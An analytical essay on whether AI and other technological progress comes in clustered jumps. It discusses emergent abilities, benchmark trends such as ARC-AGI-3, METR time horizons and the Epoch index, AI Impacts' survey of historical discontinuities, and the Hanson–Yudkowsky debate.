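People often describe the history of language models as a chain of ideas: attention, the Transformer, large-scale pretraining, instruction tuning, and reasoning trained with reinforcement learning. At each step, the developers recorded what earlier work they built on, but not what would have happened without it.

| Step | What the developers documented | What is hindsight |
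| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention to Transformer (2017) | The design keeps attention and drops the running memory, as the title *Attention Is All You Need* announces | That no other design would have scaled as well |
| Transformer to large-scale pretraining (2018–2020) | GPT-2 and GPT-3 are Transformers trained on large amounts of text | That such training would have failed with other networks |
| Pretraining to instruction tuning (from 2021) | The method takes a pretrained model and trains it further to follow instructions | That it had to wait for very large models |
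| Instruction tuning to reasoning by reinforcement (2024) | Developers apply reinforcement to a model that has already learned from text | That instruction tuning was a necessary step |

The first link, from attention to the Transformer, is the best documented. Attention began in 2014 as an addition to translation networks that read one word at a time. "Attention Is All You Need" then introduced the Transformer and showed that attention could handle translation without those networks. It would have been hard to invent the Transformer before attention.

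Gundlach's curves give a rough estimate of how much compute the Transformer saved in large-scale pretraining. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a 352-fold gain equals a little over four years of growth. If the extrapolation holds, companies could have reached 2023 performance with plain LSTMs about four years later. The Transformer greatly reduced the compute needed for this step, as a cascade requires, but the step was probably possible without it. Ho and colleagues also note that older networks improve with scale in a similarly regular way.

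The later links between methods depend mainly on model size. Ho suggests that instruction tuning with human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, even if somebody had thought of them. Forethought agrees about reasoning training, citing evidence it calls suggestive that small models stop improving much earlier and that reinforcement learning needs some early successes, as it did in the Manufactoria puzzles. If so, several of these methods needed larger models to work, and larger budgets were a common cause of their success.

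Instruction tuning seems to be optional for teaching a model to reason. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model, without instruction tuning. People who describe these methods as a sequence in which each depends on the one before usually put instruction tuning before reasoning because it was developed first.

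In shorter sequences of discoveries, later methods depend more clearly on earlier ones. In 2019 multi-query attention cut the memory that a Transformer needs for long texts, but lowered quality somewhat. Byrnes describes two later designs, grouped-query and multi-head latent attention, that recovered most of the lost quality while keeping the reduction in memory. Each fixed a fault in an earlier design, so the order could hardly have been different. The Chinchilla rule likewise corrected the rule from 2020. Other methods depend less closely on earlier work. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a survey of technical reports on language models, notes that Meta acknowledged in its Llama report that it had combined choices from earlier papers. This shows where the parts came from, but not how hard they would have been to reinvent.

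The milestones in the main chain aren't clustered in time either. They start with attention in 2014 and include GPT-3 in 2020 and the first instruction-tuned models in 2021, with gaps of three, three, one and three years. A different choice of milestones would give different gaps. Budgets also grew fourfold a year throughout, so effort was not steady.

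## Sudden jumps in what AI systems can do

Companies keep many of their training methods private, so outsiders learn about progress mainly from test scores. A score can jump because researchers made several discoveries in the same month, because one improvement helped with many tasks, or because the test gives no credit for getting most of a task right.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

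*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Performance on many tasks had improved predictably as models grew, but extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted these abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example. On such tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it.

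Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came from how performance was scored. They argued, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that all-or-nothing measures produce apparent leaps, while continuous measures change smoothly and predictably.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the answer. The model then succeeds with probability *p*^20.

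| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of 20 | All 20 right | All 100 right, on a longer task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 16.0 | 1% | 0% |
| 0.86 | 17.2 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.92 | 18.4 | 19% | 0.02% |
| 0.98 | 19.6 | 67% | 13% |

Accuracy per step rises by the same six points from each row to the next, but the last of these rises brings 48 of the 66 points gained on the 20-step task. Someone who saw only that column might look for a breakthrough between the last two rows. On the 100-step task, the same person would have seen almost nothing until the end. (The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. A model that checks its work can do much better.)

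A pass mark has the same effect. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model's underlying score *z* grows smoothly with its size *s*, as *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, but the test result is 1 if *z* is above a pass mark τ and 0 otherwise. The result jumps from 0 to 1 when *s* passes e^((τ − *b*)/*a*), even though *z* is still growing smoothly at that size.

All-or-nothing scoring is still sensible for many tasks, since a program with 16 correct steps out of 20 usually doesn't work. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. It probably should for a user, because the model has become useful, but it shouldn't for a historian counting discoveries. If ten tests in unrelated subjects each need about 20 steps, a gradual gain in reliability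 will raise scores on all ten at about the same time, without any sudden discovery.

Later work has found jumps that better scoring doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice exams. It scored them on accuracy and two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct answer. All three measures began to improve only once the model's error at predicting text had fallen below a certain level.

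Some of the remaining jumps depend on luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On some tasks, networks of the same size split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between. The split also appeared in a continuous measure, the error on the worst-predicted token of each answer. Larger networks were more likely to succeed. So if a tenth of training runs learn a skill at one size and two-thirds learn it at the next, the average rises gradually, but a company that trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump.

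*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked inside such training runs, using five sizes of the Pythia language model with ten random starts for each. A skill appeared abruptly when the model learned the attention patterns for the task, that is, which earlier words to draw on. This resembles the sudden learning in the puzzle experiments described earlier. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps. It adds that researchers still can't say in general which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal workings.

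A single underlying skill may also explain why many abilities appeared together. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes work by Lu and colleagues, who attributed the supposedly emergent abilities to memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). If they are right, much of what looked like many new abilities was one ability that many tests required.

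### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

The steepest recent rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all the games, but the leading AI models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

| Model release | Model | Standard setup | With the company's own memory features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
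| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The April score is from ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, and most of the others are from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. Zvi's posts *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* give the November scores on the standard setup. Starting with GPT-6, ARC Prize reported scores on two setups, so the earlier scores are presumably from the standard one.

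The two columns show that scores depend heavily on the test setup. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup with low reasoning effort, and 98.0% with the same effort on the other setup. ARC Prize's main results page lists the higher figure for GPT-6, so scores there appear to rise from 30% to almost 100% in 40 days. On the standard setup, they rose to 63%.

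Percentages also distort the timing of the gains, because they compress changes near 0 and 100. Measured as odds (the share scored divided by the share missed), scores rose about 20-fold between April and 9 July, fivefold in the next 15 days, then another fourfold by September and twofold by November. By this measure, the largest gain came while scores were still in single figures and few people were paying attention. The conversion is rough, because the score also depends on how many moves a model uses. Progress was very fast on either scale, but most of the apparent leap in late summer came from measuring it in percentages.

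The design of the games also makes the jumps somewhat steeper. ARC Prize found a nearly binary pattern, in which a model that understands a game's rules plays it about as efficiently as a person does. Before the launch, it had expected AI models to need many more moves than people even when they won. Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. A model that understands half the rules may score close to zero, so its understanding could improve for some time before its score does.

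Much less is known about what made the models better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 turned tasks into algebra, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that it completed five public games that no model had beaten. Astra devised a compact notation for the objects, rules and plans in each game. These details describe how the models played but don't explain how Anthropic and OpenAI trained them to do so.

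Some evidence suggests that Astra's jump was not limited to this test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how long people take to solve the problems that Astra can solve without writing out its reasoning. The researchers had earlier predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028. They roughly estimate 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, but the figure could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour because Astra could solve nearly all the problems in their set. Astra did especially well on tasks that need many sequential steps of reasoning, including the two older ARC tests. One improved skill could therefore account for gains on many kinds of puzzle.

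Practice may also have raised the scores. The test has public games, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported in the spring that players had already completed more than a million runs. The official scores use games that are not public, so memorised solutions can't explain them, but a company could have trained its models on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize could find out inexpensively how much of the rise came from the new models themselves by running the July models with September's memory features.

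### Tests for a change of pace

A single test can leap for reasons of its own, so researchers also combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), run by the research group Epoch AI, gives each model one ability number, θ. In the simplest form of this method, a model answers a question correctly with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Steady growth in θ produces an S-shaped curve on any one question, so the index removes some of the distortion that percentages cause. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

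Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tested whether the pace of progress changed between December 2021 and December 2025. Of 149 models, 17 set a new high when they came out. Epoch compared how well one straight line and two connected lines fitted these 17 models. The best-fitting bend was on 8 April 2024, when progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). Two lines nearly always fit better than one, but measures that penalise the extra flexibility still favoured the bend by between about 6 and 14 to 1. That is fairly good evidence for a sample of 17 models, though Epoch did not compare the bend with a curve that steepens gradually.

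In September 2024, five months after the supposed bend, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One likely reason for the mismatch is that Epoch forced the two lines to meet. If capabilities jumped in September and then grew faster, connected lines would fit best with an earlier bend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for such a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record on each of four measures and checked how well they predicted the next six months. On three measures, the best description was one line for ordinary models and, after a jump, a line two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Progress followed a single line on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no tools. However, the WeirdML record had only about a year of data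 from before reasoning models.

Epoch AI updated the index in September 2026, using data from before the release of GPT-6, and found that reasoning models were gaining 14 points a year and other models 6. When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was about 4.7 points above the older one, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate, and it has been straight since. A model can make a large jump on one test and still be slightly below the trend on a broad average like this index. Opus 5 had nearly quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record, but it scored 161.6 on the index when the trend for that week was 163.7.

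The other widely used measure is the *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It is how long people take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If the horizon had grown at a constant rate, all three figures would be about the same.

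Part of this speed-up depends on which tasks METR chose. When it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. Errors in the human completion times seem to affect the doubling time less. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for these errors in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons changed by much more.

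The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. A slight improvement can therefore take a model across that whole range, so progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

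This matters for the dating of the speed-up. Epoch put the bend in METR's record at October 2024, with a 40% rise in pace. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, o1-preview in September had 22, and o1 in December had 39. Most of that climb was across the flat stretch. METR's record is therefore weaker support for a change of pace in 2024 than it first appears. (Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially overall.)

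Progress is also hard to measure on long tasks. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. He concluded that the apparent acceleration in those months might be a statistical artefact. A later Anthropic model, Mythos, also stood out on METR's chart, at 16 hours. Marcus noted in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was close to the trend on Epoch's broader index, and suggested that tools such as code interpreters had contributed much of the recent gain.

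### Whether many abilities rose together

Neither measure can show by itself whether abilities rose together, because the index assumes that one number describes a model and METR's tasks nearly all involve software. Scores on individual tests are more informative. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl list several that rose during 2025 in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers over 100 fields, and from 10% to 25% on the hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath. Scores on a set of doctoral-level science questions rose from 75% to 85%. Bengio and his coauthors credit training for reasoning, and say these gains came largely without bigger training runs.

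Some abilities improved more slowly. In November 2026, METR published a larger set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that coding ability kept growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

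Abilities rose together mainly where a computer can check the answer, and at least three explanations fit that pattern. The explanation could be an insight, with reinforcement learning on checkable problems teaching models general habits that help in every subject, such as trying a second approach. It could also be a common cause, because companies used more computing power for this training and let models think for longer. Or companies may have collected practice problems for mathematics, coding and science separately, so that each score rose because of its own data. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* could not separate the first two explanations, because the changes all happened within a few months of one another.

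Comparing scores does not show whether each one rose because of its own practice problems, but comparing training runs would help. If a model trained only on mathematics also improved at coding, that explanation would be much weaker. The small experiments on combining skills described earlier found weak transfer of this kind. Companies could run the same comparison on their largest models, and may well have, but they seldom publish the results.

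Scores are even less useful for detecting a cascade, because each released model combines months of work. OpenAI may have found the improvements in GPT-6 at any time over the previous year and in any order, but they all reached the public on 2 September. The release schedule can create a cluster by itself, as it did when the makers of integer programming solvers implemented decades of published ideas at once.

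METR came closest to examining what lay behind the scores when it spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence included three internal models stronger than any public one. Without them, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the record could be read as a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of improvement before and after.

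One company's scores can also rise faster because it is catching up. On Epoch's index, the top score among Anthropic's public models rose 12.5 points between November 2025 and June 2026, while the top score across all companies' public models rose 9.4. About a quarter of Anthropic's gain therefore came from closing the gap with its rivals.

METR concluded that extra computing power did not cause the speed-up. It judged that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If so, the AI would be a common cause of many discoveries because it made the search better, and those discoveries would in turn improve the AI. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, so readers have to take METR's judgement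 largely on trust.

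## Surveys of sudden jumps in technology and of research impact

Older technologies have longer public records than AI, and researchers can study them without a company's permission. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, uses such records to look for cases in which a technology suddenly jumped ahead of its past trend. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so their figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

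A *discontinuity* is a jump above the earlier trend, and its size is the number of years of normal progress it was worth. Suppose that a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and that a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 would have taken 100 years at the old pace. Five years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. In symbols,

jump = (new value − old value)/*r* − *t*

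where *r* is the earlier rate of progress per year and *t* is the number of years since the last record.

AI Impacts counted every jump of more than ten years and found 88 of them. It also judged by eye whether each one fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, and called those that did *robust*. Only 20 of the 88 passed. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century:

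| Event | Year | Trend | Approximate jump in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Largest ship | 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude | 230 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 350 |
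| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest span | 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| Yttrium superconductor | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Few of these jumps came from a sudden discovery. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined the causes of each one. Aeroplanes, for example, had improved for 16 years before 1919, but none could fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop. The first that could was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Because the range requirement was all-or-nothing, the years of gradual improvement entered the record for transatlantic speed on a single day.

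The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant ship was a good idea. The ship lost money for years. Nuclear weapons are closer to the popular image of a breakthrough because they used a newly discovered physical process. But the project that built them also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

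### Image recognition and chess

Neither of the survey's two AI trends contains a jump of more than ten years. One covers ImageNet, an annual contest to label photographs. In 2010 and 2011, every program mislabelled at least 25% of the images. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network that helped to start the current era of AI, mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years when measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal.

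The contest was only two years old, so there was hardly a trend to compare AlexNet with. The ten-year threshold was also almost impossible to reach on the plain error rate. If AlexNet's gain of about nine points equaled four years of progress, the earlier pace was a little over two points a year. At that pace, even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years early.

Progress in chess is much better recorded. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from 1984 to 2018 from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another. The best program's rating rose so regularly that the largest jump, in 2008, equaled only four years of progress at the previous rate. Part of that jump came from new hardware, because the association moved some programs to faster computers that year, when it also began testing a much stronger program, Rybka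 3.

Chess is decent evidence that at least one kind of AI skill can improve smoothly for decades. However, two trends are too few to say much about AI in general, and measuring jumps in years of previous progress makes those in fast-moving fields look small. In 1876 the spire of Rouen Cathedral became the tallest structure then standing by about four metres. AI Impacts' method counts this as a jump of about 300 years, because the height of the tallest standing structure had barely changed for centuries. The same method counts AlexNet, which cut errors by a third, as a jump of three to six years.

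### Whether jumps come together

The survey includes two pairs of figures relevant to clustering, though AI Impacts did not emphasize them. Of all 38 trends, 53% had at least one jump, and 70% of those had another. Counting only robust jumps, 42% of trends had at least one, and 25% of those had another. Taken alone, the first pair might suggest that one jump makes another more likely, but the second seems to suggest the opposite.

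Neither conclusion follows, because the chance of a second jump shouldn't be compared with the chance of having any jump. A better comparison is with the chance benchmark described earlier, which assumes the same average number of jumps for every trend.

| Jumps in the trend | Trends, all jumps | Expected by chance (rounded) | Trends, robust jumps | Expected by chance (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
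| None | 18 | 4 | 22 | 22 |
| One | 6 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Two or more | 14 | 26 | 4 | 4 |

A quarter of the trends with one robust jump had another, almost exactly what chance alone would give. The full set of jumps does not match chance at all, because jumps are concentrated in some trends and absent from nearly half.

One advance leading to another probably explains little of this concentration of jumps. The trends range from two years of ImageNet results to about twelve thousand years of building, and longer trends have more room for jumps. Some kinds of measure also jump more often than others. Product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while measures of how well a product does its main job averaged 0.3. About a fifth of all the jumps come from two records of Royal Navy ship sizes. Those sizes grew along an accelerating curve, and all of these jumps disappear if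 one extrapolates that curve instead of a straight line or steady exponential growth.

The match for robust jumps is weaker evidence against clustering than it seems, because the test for robustness tends to reject jumps that come soon after others. After a huge jump, the normal trend is unclear, so the next jump rarely counts as a clear departure from it. For this reason, Grace judged the Meidum Pyramid not robust, even though it was worth more than a thousand years of earlier progress. It came about 40 years after the Pyramid of Djoser.

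Neither pair of figures reflects dates, which matter most for clustering. Four trends had two robust jumps each. The jumps were more than 4,500 years apart for the height of the tallest standing structure (the Pyramid of Djoser and the Eiffel Tower), 39 years apart for altitude, and 38 years apart for weapons crossing the Atlantic. In the fourth trend, the jumps were two telegraph cables that came within a decade of each other.

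The first of those cables failed after about a month, and its backers then spent years raising money for another. The *Great Eastern*, itself a jump in ship size, laid the second cable and so helped produce a jump in a different trend. Grace doubted that the job strictly needed such a large ship, and suggested that it may simply have been a good time and place for ambitious engineers to carry out risky projects, which would give the two jumps a common cause. The First World War was probably another common cause, since it produced both the Paris Gun and the bomber that Alcock and Brown modified for their flight a year later.

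A different pattern in the data better supports the idea of bursts. Grace noticed that 15 of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. If that holds up, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is likely. She described this as a quick observation that needs checking. A check should test whether the new rate of progress includes the jump itself, as it does for superconductors.

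### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature, measured in kelvin (K), or degrees above absolute zero. The first one, mercury, had to be colder than about 4 K. The record reached 23 K by 1973 and stayed there for 13 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists three jumps after that, equal to 26, 140 and 10 years of progress at the previous rate. It dates the first to 1986 and the other two to 1987, although the discoverers of the last material announced it in January 1988.

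*Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors* (Chu, Deng and Lv, 2015) describes what happened in between. Paul Chu led one of the groups involved, so this is a participant's account, but it is based partly on dated laboratory notes and a patent application.

| Date | Material | Temperature | What led to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1986 | Lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen | 35 K | A three-year search among oxides, which most physicists had ignored |
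| Winter 1986–87 | The same, under high pressure | 52 K | A routine test of the new material |
| 29 January 1987 | Yttrium in place of lanthanum | 93 K | An attempt to imitate pressure with smaller atoms |
| March 1987 | Other rare-earth metals in place of yttrium | 93–100 K | A test showing that yttrium mainly holds the crystal together |
| January 1988 | Bismuth in place of a rare earth | 105 K | A search for other atoms of similar size and charge |
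| February 1988 | Thallium in place of a rare earth, with calcium added | above 120 K | The same idea with a different element |

The link from pressure to yttrium is the most important one. Squeezing the lanthanum material raised its temperature limit more than ten times as fast as squeezing the older metal alloys did. Chu reasoned that smaller atoms might squeeze the crystal from within. Replacing barium with strontium helped, but replacing it with calcium did not. The next step was to replace lanthanum with yttrium. On 12 January 1987 he filed a patent application that included the yttrium recipe. Less than three weeks later, his former student Maw-Kuen Wu, working with his own students in Alabama, found that it worked.

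The reasoning was partly wrong. *Ion-size effects on cuprate High Temperature Superconductors* (2013) explains that the yttrium material has quite a different crystal structure from the one that inspired it, so the higher temperature did not come simply from squeezing the old crystal. The earlier discovery still made the later one easier by showing researchers where to look, though for partly mistaken reasons. *High Pressure Effects on Superconductivity* describes the same sequence of discoveries and adds that the search for a substitute for the expensive rare earths led to the thallium and bismuth materials.

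This is one of the clearest cascades in the history of technology, but effort was far from steady. According to Chu and colleagues, a physicist at an industrial laboratory told the *Wall Street Journal* in late 1987 that researchers had spent more hours on the new materials that year than on all superconductors in the previous 75 years. If that is even roughly right, the increase in effort makes a large burst of discoveries unsurprising.

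The dates suggest that extra effort was not the main cause of the largest step. Most physicists had paid little attention to the 1986 paper until news that other groups had confirmed it spread from a conference in Boston on 4 December. Wu had his result eight weeks later, when the rush had barely begun. No new family of materials beat the yttrium family during the remaining eleven months of 1987, even though thousands of physicists were looking. The physicist who spoke to the *Journal* concluded that any better material of this kind would already have turned up and advised people to look elsewhere, but the bismuth result came out within weeks.

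The rush may even have delayed that result. In the summer of 1987, groups in France and Japan reported a bismuth material that worked only below 8 K. Chu wrote "exciting, more study needed!" on their preprints in August but didn't follow up because everyone, like the greedy hill climber described earlier, was looking for materials that beat 93 K. He later thought that doing so could have brought the discovery forward by at least half a year.

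Progress then slowed. At ordinary pressure the record rose from about 125 K in 1988 to 134 K in 1993, or less than 2 K a year, and it was still 134 K when Chu and colleagues wrote in 2015. AI Impacts reports that progress sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 K a year, but the second figure does not show a lasting change of pace, because it starts in 1986 and so includes the leap to 93 K.

The size of the last jump also depends on the rate of progress used for comparison. The bismuth material raised the record by 12 K, which AI Impacts counts as ten years of progress because its average rate included the previous year's jump. At the earlier rate of 0.41 K a year, 12 K would be about 28 years of progress. Including earlier jumps in the average makes later jumps in a cluster look smaller.

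### Hanson's case for many small advances

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, accepts that such episodes happen but thinks they are rare. In AI Impacts' September 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that research on innovation finds mostly "lots of little things", with a few bigger ones now and then. He gave the example of locomotives, saying that the performance of the best one available had risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. He argued that large ideas usually need many small matching ones before they work, which spreads out their effect.

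The survey of jumps mostly supports Hanson on how lumpy progress is. Robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress accounted for only 14% of total progress in the average trend, even though the researchers looked for trends that jump. The share was 38% in the trends that had such a jump. Narrower records can be much lumpier. Four results accounted for almost nine-tenths of the progress in matrix multiplication, and two changes dominated one estimate of the gains in language model training. But Hanson is mainly interested in progress across the whole economy, where jumps in separate fields average out.

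In the same interview, Hanson said human-level AI was at least a century away, which already looks far too long. His view of lumpiness could still be right, because many small advances can add up quickly if enough arrive each year.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

The 2008 argument resumed in October 2017, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and passed the best human players after three days. It was also simpler than earlier versions, with one neural network instead of two.

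Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, AI would need a great deal of knowledge about each subject, built up by many companies, which would stop any one team from getting far ahead of the others. AlphaGo Zero came from a single laboratory, used none of the centuries of human knowledge about Go, and played better without it. In about two years, computer Go had gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than any human, with no program rewriting its own code.

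Hanson replied that computer science has always had a few simple tools that work far better than people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He thought most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, so another tool is little evidence of whether one team could overtake the rest of the world. He also compared the result to a large earthquake. Seeing one should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes occur, although two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

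The comparison is fair as far as frequency goes, but Yudkowsky was also making a point about how much one method can replace. A single clear case is some evidence for that point because it shows what is possible, and the evidence is stronger if the method also works elsewhere. Chess, which came up in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, was a small test of this. One commenter, Zvi, wondered whether the same approach would work for chess, and another, gjm, expected ordinary chess programs to beat it by searching faster. Within two months, DeepMind had published a version that beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about a day of training, and that also learned shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

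The method was an insight in the sense used here because it applied to a range of problems. Its advantage over older methods in chess was less clear. gjm roughly estimated that DeepMind's program had 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish, and that Stockfish might have done about as well with the same resources. New chips may have contributed as much to the chess result as the new idea did.

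None of this shows whether advances cluster in time. Yudkowsky argued that one advance was very large, and Hanson argued that very large advances are rare. Superconductors are a more informative case than Go by Hanson's standard of two advances in a row.

### The citation test

Hanson proposed using citation counts to settle part of the disagreement. Important papers collect more citations than minor ones, so if progress in machine learning is exceptionally lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large steps, its papers should have unusually unequal citation counts.

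Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution in most fields. This distribution is roughly *lognormal*, meaning that the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve. Hanson therefore expected citations in machine learning to be distributed much as they are in other fields. In the AI Impacts interview, he added that citations are "not that lumpy", because the most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of the total.

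That last claim needs a figure, and Hanson gave none. A lognormal curve can be mild or extremely unequal, depending on the standard deviation σ of the logarithms. The share of all citations that goes to the top tenth of papers is

Φ(σ − 1.28)

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below *x*. At σ = 0.5 the top tenth receive 22% of the citations. At σ = 1.1 they receive 43%, while the bottom half of papers share about 14%. Showing that all fields have similar curves is therefore not enough to show that progress in any of them is smooth. They might all be equally lumpy.

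Citations are also a poor measure of how large an advance was. Highly cited papers attract more citations partly because people have already seen them cited, so two equally useful papers can end up with very different counts. Hanson raised the more serious possibility that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field and not on the size of its contribution. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it was a major advance or just the best of a weak year, and every field would show the same curve however lumpy its progress was. Hanson thought this unlikely and suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

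The test also leaves out timing, so it can't distinguish a field with a burst of major papers in one year from one where they are spread evenly over twenty.

No one appears to have published an attempt to run Hanson's test on machine learning papers, although he pointed out in 2018 that the data should already exist. If citations turned out to be far more unequal in machine learning than in other fields, his position on lumpiness would be harder to defend. A similar level of inequality would be less informative, because it could mean either that progress in machine learning is ordinary or that citations are distributed similarly in every field, regardless of how the field progresses.

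## What clustered discoveries would mean for AI forecasts

Even if discoveries in AI come in clusters, AI systems could still improve smoothly. A cluster produces a visible jump only if it affects a large part of what makes a system good, rivals have not already made the same improvements one at a time, and the gain is large compared with normal progress.

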